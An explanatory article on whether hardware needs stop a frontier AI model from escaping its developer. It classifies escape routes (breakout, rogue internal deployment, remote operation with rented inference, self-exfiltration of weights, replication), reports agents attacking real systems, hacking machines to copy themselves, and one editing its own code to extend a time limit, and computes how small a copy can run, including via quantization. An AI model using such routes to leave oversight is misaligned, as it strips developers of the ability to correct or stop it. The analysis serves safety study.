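# Do hardware requirements stop an AI model from escaping?

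## What is the hardware argument, and what counts as escape?

The hardware argument is that a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, cannot escape from its developer because it can run only on large, scarce hardware. People usually raise it in response to an old worry among AI safety researchers that a model with goals its developer never intended might leave the developer's control and keep running somewhere else, where nobody could correct it or switch it off. A computer virus spreads easily because it is tiny and runs on almost anything, but a frontier model is enormous and needs machines that fill buildings, so it seems to have nowhere else to run.

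In numbered steps the argument runs:

1. To escape, a model must run on computers that its developer does not control.
2. A frontier model can run only on large, specialised hardware of the kind found in data centres.
3. Such hardware is scarce, and its owners watch who uses it, so a model could not get hold of enough of it and keep it.
4. Therefore a frontier model cannot escape.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Premise 1 is partly a choice about how to define "escape". Premise 2 is an engineering claim, and it rests on an unstated assumption that the escaped model is the full-size one, not a smaller one that is nearly as good. Premise 3 depends on the market for computing power and how well owners guard their machines.

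Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, made a version of this argument in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. He was commenting on an experiment, published by the research group Palisade Research in May 2026, in which AI agents broke into a chain of deliberately vulnerable computers and set up working copies of a model on them. Watkins said that replicating a full language model is not like copying a small worm across a network. For something as powerful as Mythos, an Anthropic model, he thought self-replication was "not currently feasible, due to the intense resource requirements involved". This claim is more careful than the four steps above, because it concerns only the present and the most powerful models. Watkins also accepted that the experiment had moved self-replication beyond pure theory, though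 he was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary hacking. Security experts in the same article added that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably look suspicious.

The hardware argument also has an economic version. An escaped model would have to pay for its computers, or keep stealing them, while companies and governments wanted the same machines to run stronger models. On this view, hardware can stop an escaped model by costing more than the model can earn, even if it is physically within reach.

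The hardware argument is easy to confuse with the idea that somebody could always pull the plug. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accepts that today's AIs run in corporate data centres but disputes that this makes them easy to stop. It argues that companies don't like switching off systems that earn them revenue, and that a smart AI might leave the data centre before anyone knew there was a reason to switch it off. The two ideas are connected, because pulling the plug works only while no copy is running on hardware that somebody else controls.

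### What running a model involves

A language model is physically a set of files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a complete copy of the weights and some fairly ordinary software has the model. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Inference uses the weights again for every fragment of text, so to run at normal speed, the weights have to be in the fast memory of the GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. Each GPU has a fixed amount of this memory. An essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital describes the usual arrangement, in which eight GPUs are wired together in a box and the boxes are stacked into a cluster that occupies a room of a data centre. Premise 2 is based on this arrangement, and its strength depends on how many GPUs a single copy of a model needs.

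On its own, a model only turns text into more text. To act in the world, it needs a harness (many authors say "scaffold"), an ordinary program that sends the model prompts, carries out its actions and stores its notes. The computer scientist Cal Newport summarizes this cycle as "Ask → Act → Report" in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps in more detail. The harness sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the types of action available. The model may write out some reasoning and then writes its next action. The harness reads that text, carries out the action on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), adds the action and its result to a running history, and sends the history back to the model for the next step. The harness keeps this history as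 text, and it is all that connects one step to the next. A harness needs little computing power and runs comfortably on a laptop.

The parts of such a system usually live on different computers. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, an essay by Buck Shlegeris, who heads that AI safety organisation, distinguishes:

- the inference server, which has the GPUs and the weights and answers requests for text;
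- the scaffold server, which runs the harness and keeps the agent's history;
- the execution server, where the agent's code runs, normally inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain it.

Shlegeris thinks the computer that holds an agent's weights and the one that runs its commands will almost surely be logically separate, and probably physically separate, even at a careless company, because that is the standard way to build such systems. He gives his own Claude agent as an example. Inference happens in Anthropic's data centre, where the weights are, while the agent's commands run on his laptop. The laptop has no access to the data centre, so an agent trying to reach its weights from there would be no better placed than any outside hacker. He complains that people talk about "the machine that the AI agent is running on" without specifying which machine they mean.

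This separation matters to the hardware argument because only the inference server needs powerful hardware. The harness can run almost anywhere, and the agent's commands can reach any computer that the execution server can connect to. If an agent's harness runs on a stranger's server while its inference still runs on the developer's, it is unclear under Premise 1 whether the agent is running on computers that the developer does not control.

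Not every system keeps its parts separate. On Shlegeris's laptop, the harness and the agent's commands run on the same machine. Sakana AI used the same setup for its automated "AI scientist", which then edited its own code to extend its time limit. Shlegeris also expects that some AI research will require model weights on the execution server itself, so an agent doing that research could access the weights with its own commands.

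### Two ideas from 2023

Researchers were studying escape well before models could do much of it. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the concept of "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, to July 2023, when it was proposed by the non-profit METR, then called ARC Evals. Kinniment and colleagues, who worked there, count a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can, without help, make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, install its own weights and harness on new systems, improve itself, and notice when a strategy is failing and try another.

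The definition does not require a system to steal its weights or break free of its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left that out because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after the weights had leaked, when the model might have them anyway. They also treat obtaining hardware as one of the skills to test, along with making the money to pay for it, whereas the hardware argument treats hardware requirements as a barrier.

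The team's tests, now dated, used four agents built from versions of GPT-4 and Claude. The agents were given twelve tasks, including installing a small public model on a rented Amazon server and writing a script to restart the agent whenever its machine rebooted. They completed only the easiest tasks, and the team judged them far from capable of ARA but warned that the tests could not rule it out for the next generation. The term has since broadened. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* notes that Anthropic's variant puts more weight on offensive skills, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving people. ARA was back in the news in October 2026, when Wright (2026), in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a ‘Digital Slime Mold’*, reported Anthropic's research on AI that could spread through smart devices.

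The other idea came from Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. In his essay *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), Leike asks whether a model could steal its own weights and copy them to a server that the model's owner doesn't control. Companies already had to worry about outside thieves, but he wrote that the world had never seen a digital system that hacks itself.

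Leike's rule of thumb was that a developer controls a model as long as the model runs on the developer's servers. Once a copy runs elsewhere, the developer depends on the owners of those machines, who may not answer or cooperate, and is unlikely to find every backup. Leike also noted that a model able to leave might never try. Whether it would try is a question of alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developer intends.

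In his essay, Leike brings up hardware when he considers what an escaped model would do next. He expected it to fall behind, because building more capable models takes many GPUs. It might settle for a business, quite possibly a criminal one, that paid its cloud bills. So Leike saw scarce hardware mainly as a limit on how capable an escaped model could become. He seems to have assumed that it could find enough hardware to keep running, which premise 3 denies.

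### Five kinds of escape

News reports and online arguments use "escape" for events that have little in common technically. The table separates five of these events by what happens and where the parts of the system would have to run.

| Kind | What happens | Where inference runs | Where the harness runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | An agent acts outside the environment it was confined to, while its weights stay put | The developer's servers, as before | Its usual place |
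| Rogue internal deployment | A model runs without authorisation on its developer's own machines | The developer's machines | The developer's machines |
| Remote operation | The harness runs elsewhere and calls the model through a service, with paid or stolen access | The servers of the developer or another provider | Any ordinary computer |
| Self-exfiltration | A model copies its own weights to hardware its developer does not control | Outside hardware large enough for the model | Outside |
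| Replication | A model sets up working copies of itself on further machines | Each new host, or a group of them | Outside, with the copies |

Most of the escapes that made headlines in 2026 were breakouts. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke through their boundaries and acted against real systems without specific authorisation. In the best-known incident, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. A breakout requires a connection from the execution server to the outside world, but no GPU has to move or change owners.

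The term "rogue internal deployment" is Shlegeris's. In Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, he defines a rogue deployment as one where the developer's safety measures are absent. External rogue deployments run on hardware the developer doesn't control, while internal ones run inside the developer's data centre. For example, an agent doing AI research on a machine that holds its own weights could start an unmonitored second copy of itself. This would be an internal rogue deployment because the copy would still be in the data centre. Employees or outside hackers could also set one up.

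Remote operation came up in an argument on the forum LessWrong after the Hugging Face attack. The post *but have the weights left the server* demanded that OpenAI show that no copy of its model was running on someone else's computer. One commenter used Shlegeris's layout to reply that getting out of a sandbox is much easier than reaching the inference server, so the weights had very likely stayed where they were. Another commenter said that the harness might leave while the weights stay, and the agent would then need only valid inference credentials to keep going. For example, the harness could run on a cheap rented server and buy inference from the same public service as any paying customer.

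Leike describes self-exfiltration, in which an agent copies its weights to an outside server and starts running there. Storing the weights takes only disk space, while running the model takes GPUs. Leike's definition is met once the copy exists, but premise 1 counts an escape only when the model runs. Copying also requires a server to receive the weights. Shlegeris remarks that finding one "might be a bit tricky" for a model, and he doesn't have one readily available himself.

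Replication often involves no escape from a developer, because the model may be open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. In the Palisade experiment, the agent copied a weight file of about 119 gigabytes to each machine it had broken into and started an inference server, and the new copy could carry on the attack. RepliBench, a set of replication tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats replication more broadly. Three of the four capabilities it tests are obtaining the weights from a controlled environment, deploying onto new systems, and acquiring the necessary money or computing power. A frontier model would need to exfiltrate itself before replicating in the wild, unless somebody else had leaked or stolen its weights.

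*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026), written for general readers, divides the subject into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system. It matches none of the five kinds above, but an agent may do it in the course of any of them. Breaking out matches breakout. Full escape is closest to self-exfiltration, and insider infiltration to rogue internal deployment, though neither match is exact. Sourbut has no separate category for remote operation, which is the awkward case for the hardware argument because the agent has only partly left. Sourbut says that breaking in and breaking out have already happened, and that full escape and insider infiltration are hypothetical but perhaps near.

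The five kinds of escape test different premises. Breakout and remote operation test premise 1, because inference stays on servers that already run the model. Rogue internal deployment also tests premise 1, because the model escapes its developer's control without leaving the developer's machines. It also raises the question of how closely a company watches its own GPUs, which is part of premise 3. The hardware argument is about self-exfiltration, where the dispute is over how much hardware a full-size copy needs (premise 2) and whether a model could rent or steal that much (premise 3). Replication by small open-weight models tests the assumption in premise 2 that only a model too large for ordinary machines is capable enough to worry about.

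## How much hardware does one copy of a large model need?

Premise 2 of the hardware argument is that a frontier model can run only on large, specialised hardware. The size of the data centres that AI companies are building is weak evidence for this, because companies use them for three very different jobs, and running one copy of a model is by far the smallest.

### Training, serving and running one copy

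Training produces a model's weights. The developer's machines process trillions of words of text and repeatedly adjust every weight, which takes vastly more arithmetic than using the finished model. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. Training it on one server with eight such chips would have taken centuries. An escaped model needs none of this hardware unless it tries to train a successor, and Leike expected a shortage of GPUs to hold it back if it did.

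Serving a model to more customers takes more hardware. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, recommends 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) because inference is more efficient when many chips share fast connections. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, the model's setup guide for a widely used inference program, gives a minimum of eight chips and suggests several servers only for "real production traffic". In vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), engineers at DaoCloud describe serving GLM-5.2, another large Chinese model, on 24 chips because they had promised short waiting times, although eight older chips are enough to run it.

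An escaped model has no customers, so premise 2 depends on the hardware for a single copy.

### How much memory a copy takes

The memory for the weights is simple to work out:

> memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights. Developers often release models with 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, though 8 and 4 bits are now common too. A model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB at 16 bits. The usual versions of Nvidia's A100 and H100, the standard data-centre chips of a few years ago, have 80 GB of memory each, so this model fits on one of them with 26 GB to spare.

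A model with one trillion parameters takes 2 TB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, which fills 25 chips of 80 GB each. At 8 bits it takes 1 TB, or 13 chips. A server with eight of these chips has 640 GB, so the model needs four servers at 16 bits (three would fall 80 GB short) and two at 8 bits.

The same model needs fewer servers as chips improve. A newer chip, the B300, has 288 GB of memory according to vLLM (2026), so a server with eight of them has 2,304 GB. The trillion-parameter model that needed four servers at 16 bits fits on one of these servers.

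The weights aren't the whole bill. Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. While a model works, it keeps some intermediate results for every token so far, because recomputing them each time would be very slow. For a standard design, this working memory is:

> memory for context = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

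Layers are the successive processing stages that each token goes through. Key-value heads are the parts of a layer that store information about earlier text. Each head stores two sets of numbers per token, a "key" used to find relevant earlier text and a "value" with the content to retrieve, which is why there is a factor of 2. Head size is how many numbers are in each set.

Suppose the 27-billion-parameter model has 64 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, and stores keys and values at 16 bits. Each token then takes 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.26 MB. A chat of 2,000 tokens would take only about half a gigabyte. But an agent's history grows with every action, and at 100,000 tokens it takes 26 GB. With the weights, the total is slightly more than 80 GB, so the model no longer fits on the single chip. At a million tokens, the context would take almost five times as much memory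 as the weights.

The formula gives much too high a figure for recent models, because developers have found ways to reduce the memory needed. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, attributes a roughly tenfold saving to one method, which compresses the stored keys and values. Kimi K3 uses this kind of compression in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 keep a summary that stays the same size however long the text becomes.

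Real setups still have more memory than the weights alone require, because context and other overheads also take up space. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) lists the company's earlier Kimi K2 models at one trillion parameters. At 8 bits, the weights should just about fit in a server with eight H200 chips, which has 1,128 GB. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives 16 chips, or two servers, as the smallest unit for 8-bit weights and a context of 128,000 tokens.

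### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the largest open-weight models have a mixture-of-experts design. In most layers of such a model, the bulk of the weights are in many separate blocks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. According to the model card (the developer's public description) for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two others run for every token. The model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or less than 4%, on a given token.

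All 2.8 trillion parameters have to be stored where the chips can read them quickly, even though the model uses only 104 billion of them for each token. The router chooses experts again in each layer and for each token, so over a page of text the model may use a large share of its experts, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

A mixture-of-experts model needs as much memory as any other model of its total size, but it does much less arithmetic and reads far fewer of its weights for each token. The design strengthens the hardware argument in one way, because it has let developers build models with enormous weight files, which are harder to host. It also weakens the argument, because it makes those models usable on machines with plenty of memory that isn't especially fast.

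### How fast a copy runs

When a model writes for a single user, the chips have to read every active weight from memory again for each new token. Reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it sets a speed limit:

> maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can read from its memory per second. An A100 reads about 2 TB per second. The 27-billion-parameter model has no experts to skip, so the chip must read all 54 GB for each token, which limits it to about 37 tokens per second, several times faster than people read.

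Real systems can fall far below the limit. Kimi K3 stores most of its weights at 4 bits, or half a byte, so its 104 billion active parameters take up about 52 GB, which must be read for each token. Sixteen of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each reading roughly 8 TB per second, could in theory do this about 2,500 times a second. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens per second on 16 such chips, about a twentieth of the theoretical rate. With this many chips, a lot of time goes into passing partial results between them and starting small operations. vLLM's developers gained about 10% just by rewriting how the chips do one type of matrix multiplication.

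They also tripled the speed, to 370 tokens per second, with speculative decoding. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass over its weights. The formula therefore limits passes per second, and a pass can yield more than one token.

One pass can also serve several conversations at once, which makes serving affordable. In *Running GLM-5.3 on B300*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and measured a total of 34,534 tokens per second on each B300 chip while every user still got 50 per second.

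Whoever controls enough hardware for one copy of a large model can run several agents on it at once, which matters for escape. overfeed.news' *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (2026) summarizes a test in which Nvidia ran GLM-5.3 on two DGX Stations, which are deskside workstations. At 4 bits, the model took about 464 GB of GPU memory. The two machines generated about 608 tokens per second across 16 simultaneous requests, or 38 per request.

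### Running from ordinary memory or disk

The weights don't have to be in GPU memory. A computer can keep them in its ordinary memory, or leave them on disk and read them in as needed. The speed formula shows how much this slows the model. The table uses typical bandwidths and gives theoretical limits, so real speeds would be lower. The "dense" model in the last column has no experts, so it has to read all its weights for each token.

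| Where the weights are | Bandwidth | Kimi K3 (52 GB per token) | Dense model, one trillion parameters at 8 bits (1 TB per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B300 chips | About 64 TB per second | About 1,200 tokens per second | 64 tokens per second |
| Ordinary memory of a large server | About 0.5 TB per second | About 10 tokens per second | One token every 2 seconds |
| A fast solid-state disk | About 0.01 TB per second | One token every 5 seconds | One token every 100 seconds |

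A 1,000-word reply is about 1,300 tokens. Kimi K3 would need at least two minutes to write one when running from ordinary memory, and almost two hours when running from disk. A task that took an agent a few hundred of these replies would take weeks from disk. The formula leaves out the time needed to read prompts, which depends more on arithmetic than on bandwidth. Agents read a lot, and ordinary processors are slow at reading long prompts.

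Some desktop machines fall between the top two rows. Nvidia's DGX Spark is a small computer with 128 GB of memory that its processor and graphics chip share. In the Nvidia forum post *GLM-5.3-Flash running on 2x DGX Spark (sm_121) day-0*, a user describes running a 320-billion-parameter model with 18 billion active parameters on two of them. At 8 bits per weight, the weights take about 329 GB (306 GiB), according to vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash*. The two machines have only 256 GB in total, so the user must have run a version with fewer bits per weight. The model generated 14.6 tokens per second, or 20 to 30 with speculative decoding. The user attributed the limit on speed to memory bandwidth.

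Another forum user ran the much larger GLM-5.2 on four Sparks, with its weights at a mix of 4 and 8 bits. *GLM-5.2 (unpruned) @ 200K context on 4× DGX Spark* gives 27 tokens per second and room for 200,000 tokens of context. These are hobbyists' own measurements, but the speeds are well within what the formula allows.

So premise 2 is too strong if "can run" means running at all. A frontier-sized model can run on a server with enough ordinary memory, and some very large models already run on computers that fit on a desk. The premise is more convincing for models that have to run fast, or run many agents at once, because that takes expensive chips with fast memory.

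### How big the largest open-weight models are

The formulas can be checked against models whose sizes are public. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the Palisade experiment, in which the team ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two H100 chips. As its name indicates, the model has 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active. Its weights took up 119 GB, or about one byte per parameter, which left about 40 GB of the chips' combined 160 GB for context and overheads. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would have taken up 244 GB and needed four chips. The team also ran Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100, as the formula predicts.

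GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is about six times larger than the bigger Qwen model. Its model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists 753 billion parameters, and SemiAnalysis found about the same number by counting what is in the files. Other sources give 744 billion, the headline figure for this family of models. Newkirk (2026), in *GLM-5.2*, gives the weights as 1.51 TB, or 2 bytes per parameter. At 8 bits they should take about 753 GB, which is too much for eight H100s but fits comfortably on eight H200s. SemiAnalysis notes that GLM-5.3 has exactly the same base model, and vLLM's *GLM 5.3* lists eight H200s as the standard setup for that version.

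Kimi K3 is nearly four times larger again. Its 2.8 trillion parameters should take 1.4 TB at half a byte each. The files the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded came to 1,561 GB, about 11% more. Roughly half of the difference comes from the 4-bit format, which adds a shared scaling factor for every 32 numbers. Most of the rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

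That extra 11% makes the model too large for eight B200 chips, which have 1,536 GB between them. It exceeds their memory by about 25 GB, according to Spheron, another cloud company. Eight B300s would have about 743 GB left over. But vLLM's developers write that the model "can barely fit" in a B300 server, perhaps because they also want room for many users' contexts.

Older chips work too, in larger numbers. vLLM's *Kimi K3* includes a tested setup with two servers of H200s, and Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s in four servers, although H100s weren't on the official list of supported chips. The hardware doesn't have to come from Nvidia, since vLLM supports servers with eight AMD chips.

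| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Size of weights | A published setup | Memory of that setup | Source for the setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion (all) | 54 GB at 16 bits, calculated | One A100 | 80 GB | Air and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion (10 billion) | About 119 GB | Two H100s | 160 GB | Air and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion (about 40 billion) | About 753 GB at 8 bits, calculated | Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | vLLM |
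| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 1,561 GB, mostly at 4 bits | Eight B300s | 2,304 GB | vLLM |

In November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger version of Kimi K3. It has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot made it by training Kimi K3 further, so the model became more capable without needing more memory. Z.ai was expected to release a larger model in December, GLM-5.5, with more than three trillion parameters, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026).

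### What this implies for closed models

The hardware argument is usually about models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so any figure is an estimate, and outsiders can't check Watkins's point about the resources Mythos needs. Air and colleagues think the most capable models may need "substantially more hardware" than the ones they tested.

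The open-weight models show how much ability can fit in one server. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. One benchmark reported by the developer can't establish that the models are equally good overall, and it doesn't show how large the closed ones are. But the Kimi model runs on eight chips, so it is hard to argue that near-frontier ability on such tasks requires a building full of them.

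A hypothetical closed model with ten trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3, would need 10 TB of memory for its weights if they were stored at 8 bits each. That would take 35 B300 chips, which means five servers. Nvidia sells a rack with 72 chips of this generation and about 20 TB of GPU memory, so one copy would take up about half of it. Such a rack is rare and expensive, but it is a tiny part of the data centre where the model was trained.

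## How far do quantization and distillation lower the requirement?

Quantization and distillation both reduce the memory needed for a model's weights. Quantization stores the same parameters with fewer bits each. Distillation trains a different model, with fewer parameters, to behave like the original. Both count against premise 2, that a frontier model can run only on large, specialised hardware, but only quantization preserves a recognisable version of the original model.

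### How quantization works

A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a much smaller set of levels. Each small group of weights has its own scale factor, which is the distance between neighbouring levels. The file stores one small whole number per weight, and software multiplies it by the group's scale factor to recover roughly the original value.

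Suppose a group has the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.04. Four bits can encode 16 whole numbers, and a simple scheme uses 15 of them, from −7 to 7. The scale factor is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10, so that the largest weight becomes 7. Dividing the weights by 0.10 gives 7, −3.1, 1.2 and −0.4, which round to 7, −3, 1 and 0. Multiplying these whole numbers by 0.10 gives 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. The table repeats this with other numbers of bits.

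| Bits | Whole numbers used | Scale factor | Numbers in the file | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −127 to 127 | 0.0055 | 127, −56, 22, −7 | 0.700, −0.309, 0.121, −0.039 |
| 4 | −7 to 7 | 0.10 | 7, −3, 1, 0 | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0 |
| 3 | −3 to 3 | 0.23 | 3, −1, 1, 0 | 0.70, −0.23, 0.23, 0 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | 0.70 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.70, 0, 0, 0 |

At 8 bits the rounding errors are tiny, but at 2 bits three of the four weights round to zero. Removing a bit at least doubles the distance between levels. Going from 16 bits to 8 saves a byte per weight, while going from 3 to 2 saves only an eighth of a byte.

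The example also shows that one unusually large weight stretches the scale for its whole group, so the small weights are rounded less accurately. Researchers have found better ways to round. GPTQ, a popular method, adjusts the weights it hasn't rounded yet to make up for the errors so far. AWQ rescales the weights so that those with the most effect on the model's output lose the least precision.

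The weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, 27 GB at 8 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits, plus a little for the scale factors. At 4 bits, a model that would otherwise need a data-centre chip can fit on a gaming graphics card.

The largest open-weight models have much less to gain from quantization. Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article by 问舟 (2026) on a Chinese technology site. But Kimi K3's published files, which total 1,561 GB, are already quantized. In a discussion on Hugging Face, one user assumed that a 4-bit version of Kimi K3 would fit in 640 GB of GPU memory, and another replied that the model is already 4-bit, so a new 4-bit version would be the same size. Making it smaller would require fewer than 4 bits. At 2 bits, the weights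 would take at least 700 GB, which would fit on three B300 chips but is still more than 20 times the memory of the best gaming card.

### How much quality rounding costs

Several research groups have measured how much quantization reduces a model's performance, and their results mostly agree. *ThinkBit* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that 8-bit and 4-bit weights cause almost no loss, while using fewer than 4 bits reduces performance most on hard problems.

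*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene et al., 2026) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. The table gives average percentage scores on six benchmarks of maths, science, programming and other reasoning.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits, GPTQ | 4 bits, AWQ | 3 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) | 72.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 67.1 | 45.7 |
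| Qwen3-30B (30 billion) | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 68.4 |

The tests used at most 100 questions per benchmark, so differences of a point or two mean little. Quantizing to 4 bits has little measurable effect. At 3 bits, the results depend heavily on the quantization method, and the larger model loses far less performance than the smaller one. This weakens the argument that hardware requirements prevent escape, because that argument concerns models much larger than either, which may tolerate quantization better still.

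*Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) reports that 4-bit weights alone caused a noticeable drop in performance with most of the methods tested. These methods round the weights after training has finished. Kimi K3's 4-bit format belongs to the same "microscaling" family, but Moonshot AI fine-tuned the model with the rounding already in place, so the weights could adapt to it.

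Quantized models can also take longer to finish a task, which benchmark scores don't measure. Lian and colleagues found that these models often write longer reasoning. With GPTQ and AWQ, the larger Qwen model wrote 4% to 14% more at 4 bits and 19% to 33% more at 3 bits. The smaller model took 292 seconds to finish one benchmark at 4 bits and 285 seconds at 16 bits, although it produced each token faster at 4 bits. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a much worse case, in which 3-bit AWQ cut a model's score on a set of maths problems from 85.6% to 47.0% and made its reasoning 4.5 times as long.

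Simple rounding usually stops working well somewhere between 3 bits and 2. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports results for Mixtral 8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model. At 16 bits, the model took 96.8 GB and averaged 72.7% on eight benchmarks. With its experts at 3 bits, it took 19.3 GB and its average fell by about 2 points, to 70.9%. With its experts at 2 bits, it took 13.1 GB, only about 6 GB less, and its average fell another 12 points, to 58.7%.

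Researchers are now getting better results at 2 bits too. In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 4.8% on the maths problems after GPTQ rounded it to 2 bits, but 78.3% after further training at that precision. *RTAQ* (2026) describes a way to store the expert weights of mixture-of-experts models in about 2 bits each. With this method, two Qwen models kept 97.7% of their average accuracy. The largest drop on any one benchmark was 7.4 points, compared with largest drops of 16.5 to 35.4 points for rival methods.

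It is unclear how far this carries over to the larger models in the hardware argument. *ProQuant* (2026), another study of very low precision, stopped at 35 billion parameters because the team lacked the resources to test models with hundreds of billions. Larger models seem to tolerate rounding better, but a model like Kimi K3, which already uses 4 bits per weight instead of 16, may have less room for further rounding.

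### Quantized agents

The evidence mostly suggests that quantization does not cripple agents, although small errors could add up over the many steps an escaped model would have to take. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of coding agents that can run the programs they write and see the results. In eight comparisons, no 4-bit agent did significantly worse.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' mistakes as well as their final scores. The agents handled simulated customer-service requests for a shop and a telecoms company, using a fixed list of tools to look up and change records. The team ran each model 456 times at each precision (16, 8 and 4 bits). No model's final score fell significantly at 8 or 4 bits. But on the telecoms tasks, one agent, built on Google's Gemma-4-31B, made more calls to tools that weren't on its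 list. These made up 19.5% of its tool calls at 16 bits and 38.3% at 4 bits. Nearly all of the wrong calls at 4 bits were to tools it had also wrongly called at 16 bits.

Quantizing the agent to 4 bits lowered its score by only 1.3 points because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task. With a limit of two, the score would have dropped by 16.7 points. This matters for escape because an agent on a closely watched network might not get ten tries. However, most of the models Jang and colleagues tested showed no significant increase in errors. Qwen3.6-27B, which the Palisade team ran on a single A100, scored 96.3% on the telecoms tasks at 16 bits and 96.9% at 4 bits, and it hardly ever called a wrong tool at either precision.

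Some of the differences between a quantized agent and the original may have little to do with precision. In *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the first point in each task where a small 4-bit agent acted differently from how the 16-bit model would have. They substituted the 16-bit model's action and let the 4-bit agent continue. This changed the result in 16% to 21% of runs, but it caused about as many failures as it prevented. Substituting an action from a second 4-bit version of the same model changed about as many results, so small agents seem to be easily affected by any change. At lower precision the damage was sometimes real, since letting the 16-bit model take over for the rest of the task clearly helped in two of five harsher settings.

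Two other results are less favourable to quantized agents. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost only 1% to 3% on workflow planning and tool use, but 10% to 15% on real-world applications. *Towards Efficient Agents* (2025) reports that even 8-bit quantization sharply reduced a research agent's success rate and caused 3.5 times as many retries. That agent's 8-bit setup may also have rounded the intermediate results of the model's calculations, which Jang and colleagues left at 16 bits.

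The tasks in these studies are short. In the telecoms tests, an agent typically took about 16 turns. A job that lasts for days would give an agent more chances to make mistakes and to fix them, so it could do better or worse than it did on these tasks.

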